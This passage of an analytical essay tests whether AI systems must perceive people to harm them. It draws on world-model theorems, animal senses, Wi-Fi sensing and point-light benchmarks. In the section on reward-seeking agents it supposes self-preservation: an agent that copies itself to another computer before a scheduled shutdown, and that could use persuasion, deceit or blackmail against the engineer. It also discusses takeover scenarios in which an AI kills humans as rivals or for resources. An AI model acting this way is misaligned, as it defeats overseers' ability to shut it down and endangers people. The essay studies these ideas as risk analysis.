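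A system without a body could learn such regularities from text, which, as Zhu notes, is full of events, actions and their consequences.

### Where the theorem doesn't apply

The result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. If the packaging agent's goals concern only the next moment, it needs to know that the buzzer works better than waiting, but not whether the buzzer works 20% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove this in a second theorem by constructing an agent that performs as well as possible on such goals whatever the probability is, so the probability cannot be inferred from its behaviour. Brooks's reactive robots are agents of this kind, and so is a simple missile. Premise 2 could be true of such systems, though the missile shows that they can still be lethal.

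Rare events are another exception. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the operator responds to the buzzer by cutting the power until morning. At depth 101, with δ = 0.1, the error could be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times that probability, so the agent may behave as if the operator never does this. The things people do to stop a machine are often rare, so an agent could have an accurate picture of the operator's routine but no picture of the emergency stop.

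The theorem also describes an idealised world. Its probabilities never change, whereas real operators learn, fall ill and change jobs. (An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt covers agents that adapt to changes in their environment, and shows that they need a model of what causes what.) The agent can always get from any state to any other, so nothing is irreversible, which rules out a person's death. The agent must also do well at a range of goals, including some about the operator's restarts, so a system that is good at one narrow job may fall outside the theorem. The theorem does not show that an agent uses its world model for planning, or that it "knows" anything in a richer sense.

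The theorem shows that if an agent is good at a wide range of long goals, its policy encodes how the environment works. A defender of premise 2 can reply that perhaps a bodiless AI could never learn how people behave, and so could never become good at long goals that people affect. The mathematics allows this, and Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. But the defender has then given up the idea of a highly capable AI that cannot perceive people. The defender is now claiming that bodiless systems will remain incompetent at such goals, which tests of real systems can check.

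### Randomised agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions: that the agent never chooses at random, and that it can see the state of the environment.

A randomised agent picks its lamp with some probability, and the examiner looks for the k at which it starts to favour the other colour. This works only if the failure rate is below one half, because an agent that always tosses a fair coin will achieve at least half of the best possible chance at an either-or goal, and the examiner can learn nothing about the operator from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker for a randomised agent, though the maximum error shrinks as goals get longer. For the operator example with δ = 0.1, the formula gives a maximum error of about 0.54 at depth 11, 0.10 at depth 101 and 0.03 at depth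 1001.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. An examiner can offer a choice between an unbroken run of restarts and an unbroken run of failures, and vary the length of each. With P = 0.2, a perfect agent prefers seven failures in a row (21%) to a single restart (20%), but prefers a single restart to eight failures in a row (17%). From those two choices, the examiner can tell that P is between 0.18 and 0.21.

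Cifuentes proves that the guarantee for randomised agents still holds when the true state is hidden and the agent's observations carry little or no information about it. The guarantee covers the probabilities of moving between the underlying states, including states that look identical to the agent. If a completely blind packaging agent did well at the either-or goals, we could still work out from its lamps how often the operator restarts the machine.

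This is because the paper defines goals in terms of true states, such as the number of actual restarts, whether or not the agent can tell that a restart has happened. To bet well on such goals, the agent must have the right odds from the start. After that it can act at random and achieve the goal without receiving any sign of success. Cifuentes admits that this is odd and notes that goals could refer to observations instead. But an agent could then perform as well as possible without encoding the underlying world, and he leaves it to future work to determine how much an examiner could recover. He also warns that the theorem might fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly.

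The extension assumes that the agent already does well at goals about hidden facts, and shows that its policy must then reflect those facts. It doesn't show that an agent with poor inputs will find out about people. Suppose the packaging agent sees only a status light, and its goal is to keep the light green. It needs information about how the light responds to the buzzer, but it might have no reason to distinguish whether an operator, a switch or an entire night shift is responsible. This is about the best support the theory offers for premise 2.

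### Knowing about people without having goals about them

Having a model of people doesn't give an agent any particular goal concerning them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A detailed model of a city's commuters could help one AI plan bus routes and another defraud the passengers.

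In the formal theory, a world model alone does not determine a goal. In planning, a program starts with a world model and a goal and works out a policy. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, it starts with a world model and a policy and works out the goal. Richens and colleagues note that it can fully determine the goal only if it knows the best policy in several different environments.

The thesis concerns what is possible, and training might still make some combinations much more likely than others. A commenter made a version of this point on *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a LessWrong post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The commenter argued that developers in effect give current language models values by fine-tuning them to prefer some kinds of text to others, and that good values are an easier target than people once feared because the models already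 understand human concepts well. Soares agreed that the models show some understanding of human values but saw little evidence that they care about humans. He wrote that the worry had always been that "the AI knows but doesn't care". He compared the models to monkeys, which behave in ways that spread their genes without having any concept of genetic fitness.

The commenter's position seems reasonable for the models people were using, but Soares was mainly worried about what happens when a much more powerful system pursues its values to extremes, which current behaviour can't settle. Both assumed that an AI would know about people, which matters more for the perception argument.

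### Goals defined on the system's own inputs

A system's goal might not refer to people, or to anything else outside the system. For example, an agent's only goal might be to keep its reward, a number in its own input, as high as possible. The agent could still have a reason to take people into account, because they can change that number. An engineer might correct a faulty sensor, revise the scoring or turn off the computer, and any of these could reduce the total reward the agent collects.

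Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied idealised agents of this kind in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They gave the agents a "delusion box", which let them rewrite their own inputs. An agent that maximises reward could use the box to give itself the maximum reward indefinitely. Damage to its code could still end this, so under what Ring and Orseau considered reasonable conditions, it behaved like an agent whose only task was to survive. Anyone able to delete or rewrite that code would matter to such an agent, even though its goal refers only to its inputs. These agents are theoretical and have unlimited computing power, and how closely real systems resemble them is an open question.

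The theorems also guarantee least for goals of this sort, since Cifuentes shows that an agent with goals about observations can sometimes do without a model of the underlying world. For example, an agent might register only that its reward tends to stop at about six on weekdays. Even if it had no concept of the engineer who switches it off, that pattern could be enough to make it copy itself to another computer before six. If the agent can also read the engineer's emails, it will predict the shutdown better by modelling the engineer as a person with plans than by relying on the time of day. Such a model also gives it more options, including persuasion, deceit and blackmail.

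### Harm from an indifferent system

Everything so far concerns what an agent has to know about people to act on them. Premise 4 adds that an AI doesn't threaten what it can't target. Soares explains in his post why he thinks a very powerful AI that was truly indifferent to humans would destroy them anyway.

Soares begins with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Living things also contain energy, and an AI can carry out almost any large project better or faster with more energy. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area, though he admits that he hasn't checked the calculation in years. The AI could use the biosphere's energy as well as the sun's much larger supply, and would have a reason to do so as long as the biosphere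 yielded more energy than it took to collect. An AI that enclosed the sun in a shell of collectors would also freeze the Earth, even if it left every human body alone.

None of this requires the AI to single out people, but his other main reason does. Humans who have built one superintelligence might build a second that could rival the first, so the first would gain by getting rid of humans. In that case the AI would target people as obstacles. An AI that fits premise 2 would have no such reason, so only the argument from resources counts against premise 4.

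Soares also responds to the hope that an AI would leave people alone, much as people leave many animals alone. The number of horses fell dramatically after cars were invented, and he says the rest remain because some people enjoy having them. An AI that cared about humans in that way wouldn't kill them, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to build one.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that Soares had ignored how much an AI would gain by killing humans. He guessed that it would increase the AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth habitable might slow the AI down by about a month. If sparing people requires so little, even a slight preference for keeping them alive would be enough for the AI to do it. Christiano noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would willingly spend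 more than that on many things, including the good treatment of fictional characters. He thought the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions was closer to 50% than 99%.

He thought death through pure indifference was possible but less likely than some other routes. AI systems at war with one another might seize resources from people, or develop very fast to gain a few days' advantage. A fairly weak AI might kill many people while taking power, or an AI might have a specific preference that left no room for people, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. Several of these routes could also kill people whom no system was targeting.

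Soares replied that he had been answering a narrower question, which was what follows if the AI doesn't care about people at all. He accepted that a full case for extinction also needs an argument that it won't care. Other readers questioned how powerful the AI would be. One suggested that the first AI to attempt to wipe out humanity might well lack the means, and that its failure would warn people. Another doubted that the nearby planets could supply enough material to enclose the sun. Someone else answered that they could, and that blocking only the light that reaches the Earth would take far less. Estimates of the overall risk are very uncertain guesses. One commenter first gave a 50% chance that a takeover by an AI with the wrong goals would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to about 20%.

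Christiano's objection is the strongest of these, but a defender of the perception argument can't easily use it. A slight preference for keeping people alive has no effect unless the AI has information about which things are people and what would kill them. Another commenter suggested that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings, but this would require the same kind of information. An AI that fitted premise 2 could have neither the preference nor the respect. It might still happen to spare people for another reason, such as a preference for leaving atmospheres as it found them, but otherwise it would be the indifferent AI that Soares describes. Premise 2, if true, therefore makes premise 4 harder to defend.

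An AI with limited abilities could also harm people without targeting them. A program that runs a hydroelectric dam to earn as much as possible might open the gates whenever the price of electricity peaks, regardless of who is fishing downstream. To do this, it needs control of the gates and a feed of prices, but no information about the anglers, who would be safer if it had some.

### Side effects and the need for a model of people

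A simple experiment shows how this kind of harm can arise in a system that learns. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike and colleagues built several small grid environments. In one, an agent earns more reward the sooner it reaches a goal, and a box stands in its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, from which the agent can never retrieve it, while a slightly longer route leaves the box movable. The reward doesn't depend on what happens to the box, but a separate score, hidden from the agent, does. The researchers trained two standard learning agents, and both did well on reward but badly on the hidden score.

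The agents' input included the box throughout, but nothing in their training made its position matter. The result illustrates the orthogonality thesis on a very small scale, because an agent can have full information about a thing and still treat it as an obstacle. A box on a grid isn't a person, though, and the result doesn't show how often large systems would behave this way.

The perception argument faces a problem whether or not an AI encodes information about people. An agent that reliably achieves long goals in a world full of people will probably encode what they do, at least where their actions affect those goals, so it will have some of the information that premise 2 says it lacks. If an agent encodes nothing about people, it can't take precautions on their behalf, although perceiving them isn't enough to keep them safe. Several safety proposals that Richens and colleagues discuss,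 such as having an AI predict human responses or weigh the harm an action would do, need an accurate predictive model of the agent and its surroundings.

An agent can also fall between the two. The packaging agent has a good estimate of how often the operator restarts the machine but no information about how well the operator sleeps. It can influence the operator effectively without being able to detect the damage.

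The dilemma doesn't cover every system. Some are too weak to do much harm, and others work where there are no people to hurt. Designers can also protect people from outside the system, as the guard on an industrial press protects hands that the press can't detect. Another option might be to penalise an agent for any change it can't undo. This could protect people without giving the agent a category for them, provided that injuries are among the changes it can predict. None of these protections relies on the system's failure to perceive people. That failure is part of why an unguarded press is dangerous, since it responds to a hand exactly as it does to a sheet of metal.

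## How animals, blind people and devices detect humans by other senses

Some animals and machines find people by smell, body heat or reflected radio waves. This counts against the inference in premise 2 that a system can't single out humans because its senses are unlike ours. An industrial press would need only a suitable sensor to tell a hand from metal, and that sensor wouldn't have to resemble an eye or an ear.

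### The tick's Umwelt

In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), the biologist Jakob von Uexküll described how an eyeless tick finds a meal. It uses its light-sensitive skin to climb to the tip of a branch, where it waits. It lets go when it smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin glands give off. If it lands on something warm, it feels its way to a bare patch of skin and bores in. Uexküll added that it will drink any liquid of the right temperature. Parts of this account are outdated, since many ticks grab a passing animal instead of dropping onto it.

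Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal's senses and actions make available to it. The tick's Umwelt contains a smell, warmth and a texture, but not a mammal's face or voice.

Feiten (2022), in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt*, points out that Uexküll used "Umwelt" to mean both the features of the surroundings that a species can sense and act on, which a biologist can study from outside, and the animal's private experience, which nobody else can reach. "Perceive" has the same double meaning in premise 2. The tick's behaviour shows that it takes in information about mammals, but not whether it feels anything.

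A defender of premise 2 can point out that the tick's cues fit a deer as well as a hiker, so the tick detects mammals without recognising humans. Some mosquitoes, however, can distinguish humans from other mammals.

### How a mosquito tells a person from a guinea pig

Two forms of the mosquito *Aedes aegypti* live within a few hundred metres of each other at Rabai in Kenya. One breeds in water jugs inside houses, the other in tree holes in the forest. In 2009 the biologist Carolyn McBride and her colleagues collected larvae from both places and raised them in New York. When the adults could bite either humans or guinea pigs, the house mosquitoes mostly chose humans and the forest ones tended to choose guinea pigs, according to Rockefeller University's *Research suggests how mosquitoes evolved an attraction to human scent*. The team also offered them nylon sleeves worn by humans or guinea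 pigs, and IFLScience explained that this ruled out the carbon dioxide in breath as the attraction.

To find the genes responsible, the researchers crossed the two forms, sorted thousands of the grandchildren by the odour they preferred, and compared the groups. Fourteen genes were strongly linked to a preference for humans. One of them, Or4, makes a smell receptor that responds to sulcatone, a chemical the team found in the odour of humans but not of guinea pigs. But sulcatone is only part of the explanation, because adding it to guinea pig odour didn't make that odour more attractive to the house mosquitoes. In a different species, *Anopheles coluzzii*, *Knockout of OR39 reveals redundancy in the olfactory pathway* reports that removing a sulcatone receptor left the response to human odour unchanged.

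McBride's later group at Princeton studied how the mosquito's brain tells humans from animals. Zhilei Zhao bred mosquitoes whose brain cells lit up when active, then blew odours at them under a microscope. The odours came from sixteen humans (who had gone several days without a shower and then lain naked in a Teflon bag), two rats, two guinea pigs, two quail, a sheep and four dogs. Only two of the brain's 60 or so smell centres helped tell humans from animals, according to Princeton University's *How mosquito brains encode human odor so they can seek us out*, though the researchers had expected many to be involved. One responded to many odours and the other to human odour. *Biology and Behaviour of Aedes aegypti in the Human Environment*, a review of the field, says the second barely reacts to animal odour. It is tuned to decanal and undecanal, two chemicals that are especially plentiful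 in human odour.

Neither chemical is unique to people. Most mammals give off much the same compounds in slightly different proportions, so the mosquito relies on the blend. The choice tests used only one sheep and two rats, but they also indicate that mosquitoes distinguish humans from at least some other animals. The mechanism is so simple that it surprised the researchers who found it.

Perception in the functional sense requires information that is good enough to guide behaviour. Smell gives mosquitoes such information, and they find people well enough to spread dengue. A defender might object that the mosquito responds to a smell and not to a human being, since an artificial blend could fool it, as the Princeton team hopes to do with traps. But people make similar mistakes, for instance when they take a shop dummy for a person.

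It is less clear whether mosquitoes can identify individual people. *Cyphers and cycles* reports that they prefer some people to others because of odour, but a mosquito could prefer one person's smell without any record of who that person is.

### Finding skin by its heat

Human skin gives off infrared radiation at wavelengths far too long for human eyes to see. Earlier experiments that tested this radiation alone suggested that mosquitoes ignore it. In *Thermal infrared directs host-seeking behaviour in Aedes aegypti mosquitoes*, Chandel, DeBeaubien and colleagues (2024) tested how mosquitoes respond when it is combined with other signs of a human.

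Researchers put 80 female mosquitoes in a cage facing two plates, one at about skin temperature (34 °C) and the other at air temperature (29.5 °C). A gap and a thin plastic film let infrared radiation through but kept warm air away. Software counted the mosquitoes that landed, walked about and pushed their mouthparts through the mesh. Carbon dioxide, human odour or infrared alone produced little or no response. With carbon dioxide and odour together, an average of 6.5% of the mosquitoes were searching at any moment, and adding infrared raised this to 12.9%.

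The mosquitoes also used the radiation to decide where to go. When both sides had odour and carbon dioxide but only one had infrared, nearly four-fifths of the searching took place on the infrared side. The preference almost disappeared when the researchers blocked the radiation. It was strongest for a plate at 34 °C and slightly weaker at 40 °C, so the mosquitoes weren't simply heading for the hottest thing. With a plate about the size of a person's trunk, the effect was still strong at 70 cm but had gone by 90 cm.

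Infrared is a poor way to find people when their surroundings are about as warm as they are. In air at 34 °C, the plate no longer stood out and the insects lost their preference. Chandel and colleagues say that the insects combine several cues because no single one is enough to distinguish humans from other targets. This matters for the perception argument because an AI system's inputs might be enough in combination even if each is inadequate alone.

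Mosquitoes that lose part of their sense of smell can become better at finding people, even though they are worse at telling them from other warm animals. Earlier work had shown that mutants without a whole class of working smell receptors still go to humans but no longer strongly prefer them to other animals. *Cross-modal sensory compensation increases mosquito attraction to humans* (Morita, Lyn and colleagues, 2025) found that such mutants were more drawn than normal mosquitoes to a surface at skin temperature and to a human arm beside the cage. A system with poor information about what humans are may therefore still be good at reaching them.

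### How feeding switches the search on and off

A female mosquito needs protein from blood to make eggs, and her attraction to people changes with that need. In *Two neuropeptides that promote blood feeding in Anopheles stephensi mosquitoes*, Bansal, Pillai and colleagues (2026) let females choose between two arms of a Y-shaped tube, one of which carried signs of a human. Newly emerged females showed no preference, but five days later they strongly preferred the human arm. After a blood meal, mated females lost this attraction until they had laid their eggs. In *Aedes aegypti*, the pause lasts about three days, and *Functional and Genetic Characterization of Neuropeptide Y-Like Receptors in Aedes aegypti* describes how females are instead attracted to signs of a good place to lay eggs.

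A full stomach explains only part of the pause. Females that fill up on salt water start searching again after about 24 hours, once the swelling has gone down, whereas blood stops them for days. *Next-generation neuropeptide Y receptor small-molecule agonists inhibit mosquito-biting behavior* (Zeledon, Baxt and colleagues, 2024) studied a receptor that signals fullness after a blood meal. Mosquitoes without a working signal keep searching for hosts when they have no use for more blood. The researchers made 128 compounds that might switch the receptor on and tested 30 of them by mixing them into salt water that mosquitoes drank. Three of the compounds reduced biting of a live mouse two days later, even though the mosquitoes had drunk no blood.

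An animal's need also affects how long it keeps responding to a brief signal. In *A persistent behavioral state enables sustained predation of humans by mosquitoes*, researchers used light to trigger the nerve cells that normally respond to carbon dioxide. Five seconds of this stimulation could make females gorge on a blood substitute up to 14 minutes later. Males didn't respond this way, and neither did females that had already fed on blood.

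So in mosquitoes, having a goal is closely linked to using the senses to find people. After a meal, the sense organs might become less sensitive, or areas deeper in the brain might stop responding to signals that still arrive. There is some evidence for both. *Feeding-induced changes in allatostatin-A and short neuropeptide F in the antennal lobes* reports chemical changes after feeding in the first part of the brain to receive smells. Bansal and colleagues found a group of cells elsewhere in the brain that make a hunger signal only when the female is ready for blood.

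The experiments with drugs and broken receptors suggest that a mosquito's search for people depends on a signal of need rather than on the need itself. A mosquito with the right compound in her system stops looking for blood even while she is short of protein. Someone who agrees with Rao that a creature needs something of its own at stake could still cite the mosquito as support, because her body needs what people contain and a program in a data centre has no such need. But there is no obvious reason why an instruction such as "find out who approved this invoice" could not play the role of the signal in software, by making information about people relevant to the task.

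A fed mosquito doesn't have to relearn what a human smells like when her appetite returns. For the three days before that, she can still find people but has no tendency to, so watching her then would give a poor idea of what she can perceive.

### How far the comparison with animals goes

Ticks and mosquitoes have bodies, so they are evidence only about the part of premise 2 that concerns senses. They also inherit their detectors from ancestors that found hosts and bred. According to *Genomics of urban adaptation and exaptation in mosquitoes*, most mosquito lineages that prefer humans are much older than modern cities, and in some cases the preference evolved only where people lived close together in large numbers. We shouldn't assume that a system without this history would happen to have the right sensor.

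But the mosquito's history only explains how it came to have its detector, and doesn't establish what kind of detector is needed to recognize humans. For the detector to develop, it was enough that telling humans apart from other things brought some advantage and that the available signals differed between them. Training a language model on text about people can meet both conditions, though only tests can show how well a particular model detects humans.

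### What people born blind know about appearance

People blind from birth can find other people by voice, footsteps and touch. Morita and colleagues note that blind people often have better hearing and touch than sighted people. It is harder to say how much people can learn about a sense they lack, which matters here because a model trained only on text lacks every sense.

For *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 adults who had been blind from birth, and two groups of sighted adults, to order animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on everything except colour.

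Kim, Elli and Bedny concluded that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a bat is a mammal that flies can infer that it has fur and wings. Colour is harder to infer, because little else about an elephant implies that it is grey. If blind people instead learned about appearance by remembering what sighted people tell them, colour would be an odd exception, because it was the feature that sighted people found easiest to put into words.

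In a later study, *Shared understanding of color among congenitally blind and sighted adults* (2021), Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that a banana is yellow, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups expected two bananas to match in colour more reliably than two cars, and gave similar explanations for this. The blind participants lacked some facts, and presumably the experience of yellow, but they understood how colour works well.

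These results weaken premise 2 because they show that people can acquire structured information about appearance without sight, but they don't show that language alone is enough. Blind people have bodies, and stroking cats, handling toys and bumping into furniture may help them make sense of descriptions. Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan came closer to testing language alone in a reply to the 2019 study. They used a program with no body or senses, trained only on which words occur near which others. The similarities it computed between animal names partly matched how blind and sighted people judged the animals' appearance, though it held far less information about animals than any of the participants did.

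### Held and Hein's kittens

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment on the other side of this question. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for up to three hours a day inside a striped drum. One kitten walked around the drum in a harness, and a system of bars carried the other, which sat in a small box, through the same movements. Both saw roughly the same moving stripes, but only the walking kitten caused the movement.

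The walkers soon behaved normally. They stretched out their paws as a surface came near, blinked at approaching objects and avoided the deep side of a glass-covered drop. The passengers failed these tests and stepped onto the deep side about as often as the shallow one. Receiving the right images wasn't enough for them to guide their movements by sight. A defender of premise 2 could reasonably compare the passengers to a model that learns from other people's photographs and videos.

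Later work supports part of this interpretation. In 1970 Hein, Held and a colleague gave kittens active experience with one eye open and passive experience with the other. The kittens could guide their movements by sight when using the first eye but not the second. General weakness or fear can't easily explain this, because each kitten was tested with both eyes. But Richard Walk and colleagues reported in the 1980s that kittens could learn to avoid the deep side without walking around if they had something interesting to watch, such as moving toy cars. The original passengers may have failed partly because they had nothing interesting to watch in the drum.

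The passenger kittens' deficits were also fairly specific. They could follow a moving object with their eyes, and those that Held and Hein retested after two days of running about in a lit room had caught up. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about how an animal learns to place its paws, but very little about whether a passive observer can tell a person from a chair. It gives a reason to expect a model trained only on recordings to be clumsy at controlling a robot. An AI agent isn't purely passive, since its commands affect what it receives, though it may have had little practice at acting and observing the results during training.

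### Seeing people with Wi-Fi

Devices test premise 2 more directly than animals do, because many of them, including Wi-Fi routers, have no more of a body than a server in a data centre.

People disturb the radio waves that pass between a router and other devices. *DensePose From WiFi* (2022), by Jiaqi Geng, Dong Huang and Fernando De la Torre, describes a system that uses these disturbances to detect people. A neural network maps where the surfaces of their bodies are, using changes in the strength and timing of signals between three transmitting and three receiving antennas. In room layouts from its training data, the system scored about 87 out of 100 for locating people roughly, on a measure that penalises both missed people and false alarms. In a new layout it scored about 52. It also performed poorly with unusual poses and with three or more people at once.

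Wi-Fi can sometimes identify people too. In 2025 Julian Todt, Felix Morsbach and Thorsten Strufe of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology recorded 197 people walking past Wi-Fi equipment. Their software identified each participant with close to 100% accuracy from the unencrypted feedback that ordinary devices send to a router. It needed earlier recordings of the same people, so it couldn't have named a stranger. Results from one laboratory setting also may not carry over to a crowded café.

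These systems contradict premise 2 as worded. Radio waves are unlike anything human senses pick up, and the equipment has no animal body, but the software detects people and in one case tells them apart. A fair objection to the first example is that Geng, Huang and De la Torre trained their network on the output of a program that used camera images, so it learned what to look for from something closer to human sight. But after training, the network no longer needed the camera.

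A defender could also say that the purpose belongs to the engineers. *Reinterpreting Uexküll's concept of Umwelt* (Han and Sun, 2025) attributes a similar view to Uexküll, that an artefact serves a purpose only because humans designed it to. This seems right about a router, which has no use for the information that somebody is in the kitchen. However, premise 2 is about what a system can pick out, not about its goals. An AI agent with access to the router's software could use the information for whatever task it was doing, including tasks the router's designers never considered.

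Machines can also follow people by accident. In an essay on whether robots have an Umwelt, Rahul Murdeshwar repeats a story about the robot "tortoises" that the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built around 1950. They steered towards light and seemed to head for women's legs, possibly because nylon stockings reflected it. If that explanation is correct, the tortoises approached people even though nothing in their circuits represented a person.

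### Harm from things that perceive nothing

Viruses are relevant to premise 4, that an AI doesn't threaten what it can't target. A virus has no senses, so it can't detect people, and it has no behaviour that information could guide. It attaches to a cell when molecules on its surface fit molecules on the cell's surface. Yet the World Health Organization estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic led to about 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021.

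The comparison with viruses is limited because they copy themselves inside human cells and evolve to do it better, so their harmfulness comes from a close physical fit with the human body that software lacks. Viruses show that serious harm doesn't require perception, but they don't show how likely an AI would be to cause it. *Optogenetic Analysis of Behavior in the Mosquito Aedes aegypti* attributes hundreds of thousands of deaths a year to malaria parasites. These are a less clear example of harm without perception because they are living cells that respond to chemicals around them. But detecting a chemical in the blood is very different from perceiving a human, and there is no reason to think the parasite has any information about the person it is killing.

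The malaria parasite and the dengue virus cannot find humans, but both usually reach people inside mosquitoes, which can find them.

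## Tests of whether AI models recognise human faces, bodies and movement

Software mostly recognises humans easily in ordinary pictures. One might expect this, since mosquitoes find people with a few simple cues, and the photographs and video that multimodal AI models can receive carry far more information. The main exception is the point-light display, a film of moving dots that Kadambi and colleagues cite when they argue that people understand one another's movements through their own bodies.

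### Naming an action from moving dots

Point-light displays, which the psychologist Gunnar Johansson made well known in 1973, show a person as dots at the main joints, such as the elbows and knees. Viewers may not recognise a person in a still frame, but most do as soon as the dots move. They can often judge the person's mood and sometimes tell who it is.

*Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) presents ActPLD as the first test of these models on point-light displays. It has 158 films of one person doing things such as boxing, mopping a floor or laughing, and 70 films of two people doing things such as shaking hands or quarrelling. All the films come from recordings of real people's movements. The researchers gave six models eight frames from each film and three possible answers, so guessing would be right about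 33% of the time. The answers were actions in one version of the test and intentions in the other. The researchers also scored whether each model's written description of the film fitted the right answer.

Two people who took the test got 93% right on the single-person films. The table shows the percentage of the time each model picked the right action and its average over all four scores (picking actions, describing actions, picking intentions and describing intentions).

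| Model | One person: picking the action | One person: average | Two people: picking the action | Two people: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 40 | 33 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 37 | 38 | 27 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 41 | 35 | 41 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 35 | 41 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41 | 34 | 26 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 | 34 | 37 | 30 |

Some models did worse with two people, while others did better, and Kadambi and colleagues suggest that the second figure gave the models that improved useful context. Humans again scored above 90% on these films, though the paper reports the score as 93.5% in the text and 96.5% in a chart.

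Most of the models' scores are hard to distinguish from guessing. Someone who guessed on all 158 single-person films would usually score between 26% and 41%, and nine of the twelve multiple-choice scores fall in that range. The twelve scores average about 38%, so the models probably got a little information from the dots. Kadambi and colleagues write that every model beat chance on the two-person films, but five of the twelve multiple-choice scores they list for those films are below the 33% expected from guessing.

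Of the experimental results, this one best supports premise 2. Models that can describe an ordinary photograph do hardly better than chance at interpreting human movement when skin, clothes and scenery are removed.

### Why the scores may understate what models can do

The human score is imprecise because it is based on two people, but the gap is so large that testing more people probably wouldn't close it. The frames are a bigger problem, because they were consecutive and only 128 pixels square. At 30 frames a second, a common rate for video, eight consecutive frames cover about a quarter of a second, less than one step of a walk. Gemini received its eight frames pasted into a single picture. Kadambi and colleagues accept that frames sampled from such films may contain too little information about position. If the two people watched whole films, they had a much easier task.

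Another weakness of the description scores is that Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them and was also one of the six models under test. It earned the highest description scores on the two-person films. That may be a coincidence, but Kadambi and colleagues mention some evidence in their paper on embodiment that language models favour their own output when they act as judges. It is also unclear what guessing would score on descriptions, so the 33% benchmark may not apply to half of the data.

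ActPLD tests whether a model can tell what the person is doing. Every answer on offer is a human action, so the test can't show whether the model registered that the dots were a person. A model might recognise a human figure and still be unable to tell washing windows from directing traffic. ActPLD therefore measures a fourth ability that usually comes after recognition, rather than detection, recognition or identification in the sense premise 2 requires.

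### The dots that looked like a constellation

The constellation mistake described earlier comes closer to a test of recognition. In their paper on embodiment, Kadambi and colleagues used a single still picture of dots arranged like a person with outstretched limbs, a pose that makes the body easier to see. Gemini 2.0 misread the picture. The paper is inconsistent about which later versions did better, naming Gemini 2.5 Pro in the text but Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Pro in a caption. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all failed when the researchers rotated the picture by 20 degrees.

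These demonstrations use one picture and report no error rates, so they can't show how often a model would fail. "Constellation" is also a reasonable description of some dots in a still image. The failure after rotation is more informative, because people lean, fall and lie down, and a system that understood well how a body fits together should cope with a slight tilt. Perhaps the newer models had learned little more than what pictures of upright dot figures usually look like.

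UCLA Health attributes human success on this test to a lifetime of bodily experience, but reports in the same press release that even newborns recognise such figures as human. Newborns have kicked and stretched but never walked or thrown a ball, so their response to the dots can't depend on much practice at those actions. An inherited tendency to notice living movement would explain their response at least as well. Kadambi and colleagues say that humans seem to have brain resources dedicated to this kind of motion, though they think these resources are closely tied to our sense of our own bodies. If the ability is inherited, engineers might be able to supply what the models lack without giving them bodies.

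### Networks that recognise actions from motion alone

Engineers have had some success building small networks to recognise human actions from moving dots. *Flow Snapshot Neurons in Action* (Han, Wang and Zhang, 2024) describes one that classifies a film using only estimates of how each patch of the picture moves between frames. The network was trained on ordinary videos of ten actions and never on dots. Shown displays with only six dots, it named the right action 69% of the time, where guessing would score 10%. An enlarged version did about as well as the study's 88 human participants. Shuffling the frames cut the original network's accuracy on six dots to 33%, so it relied on the order of the movement as well as the arrangement of the dots.

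The network and the human participants also passed 40% when they had only three frames, spread across the whole film. This suggests that the problem with ActPLD's eight frames may be the short time they cover more than their number, although the results aren't directly comparable because one study offered a choice of ten actions and the other a choice of three.

The network did much worse on a harder test, scoring 20% when it had 60 actions to choose from, but six standard video networks all scored below 7% on the same test. Existing models did only slightly better than chance on the ten-action displays.

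In *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, Kumar and Giese (2026) removed even more of the body's shape. They took videos of five exercises, including push-ups and lunges, and replaced the picture with visual noise that moved as the original had. Any single frame looked like the static on an old television. In a second version, flickering dots in the background made it harder to separate the moving body from its surroundings. Twenty-two people who had practised only on the ordinary videos named the exercise correctly 84% of the time in the first version and 79% in the second, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

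The accuracy of most standard video models fell sharply on these films. One of them, MViTv2, got every ordinary video right but scored only 27% and 21% on the two kinds of noise. Kumar and Giese built a network with one pathway for appearance and one for motion. Trained only on ordinary videos, it scored 68% and 64%. With only the appearance pathway, it scored 25% and 20%, while the motion pathway alone was nearly as accurate on the noise as the full network. The network also gives less weight to specks that don't move in step with their neighbours. Without that feature, its score on the version with flickering dots dropped from 64% to 33%.

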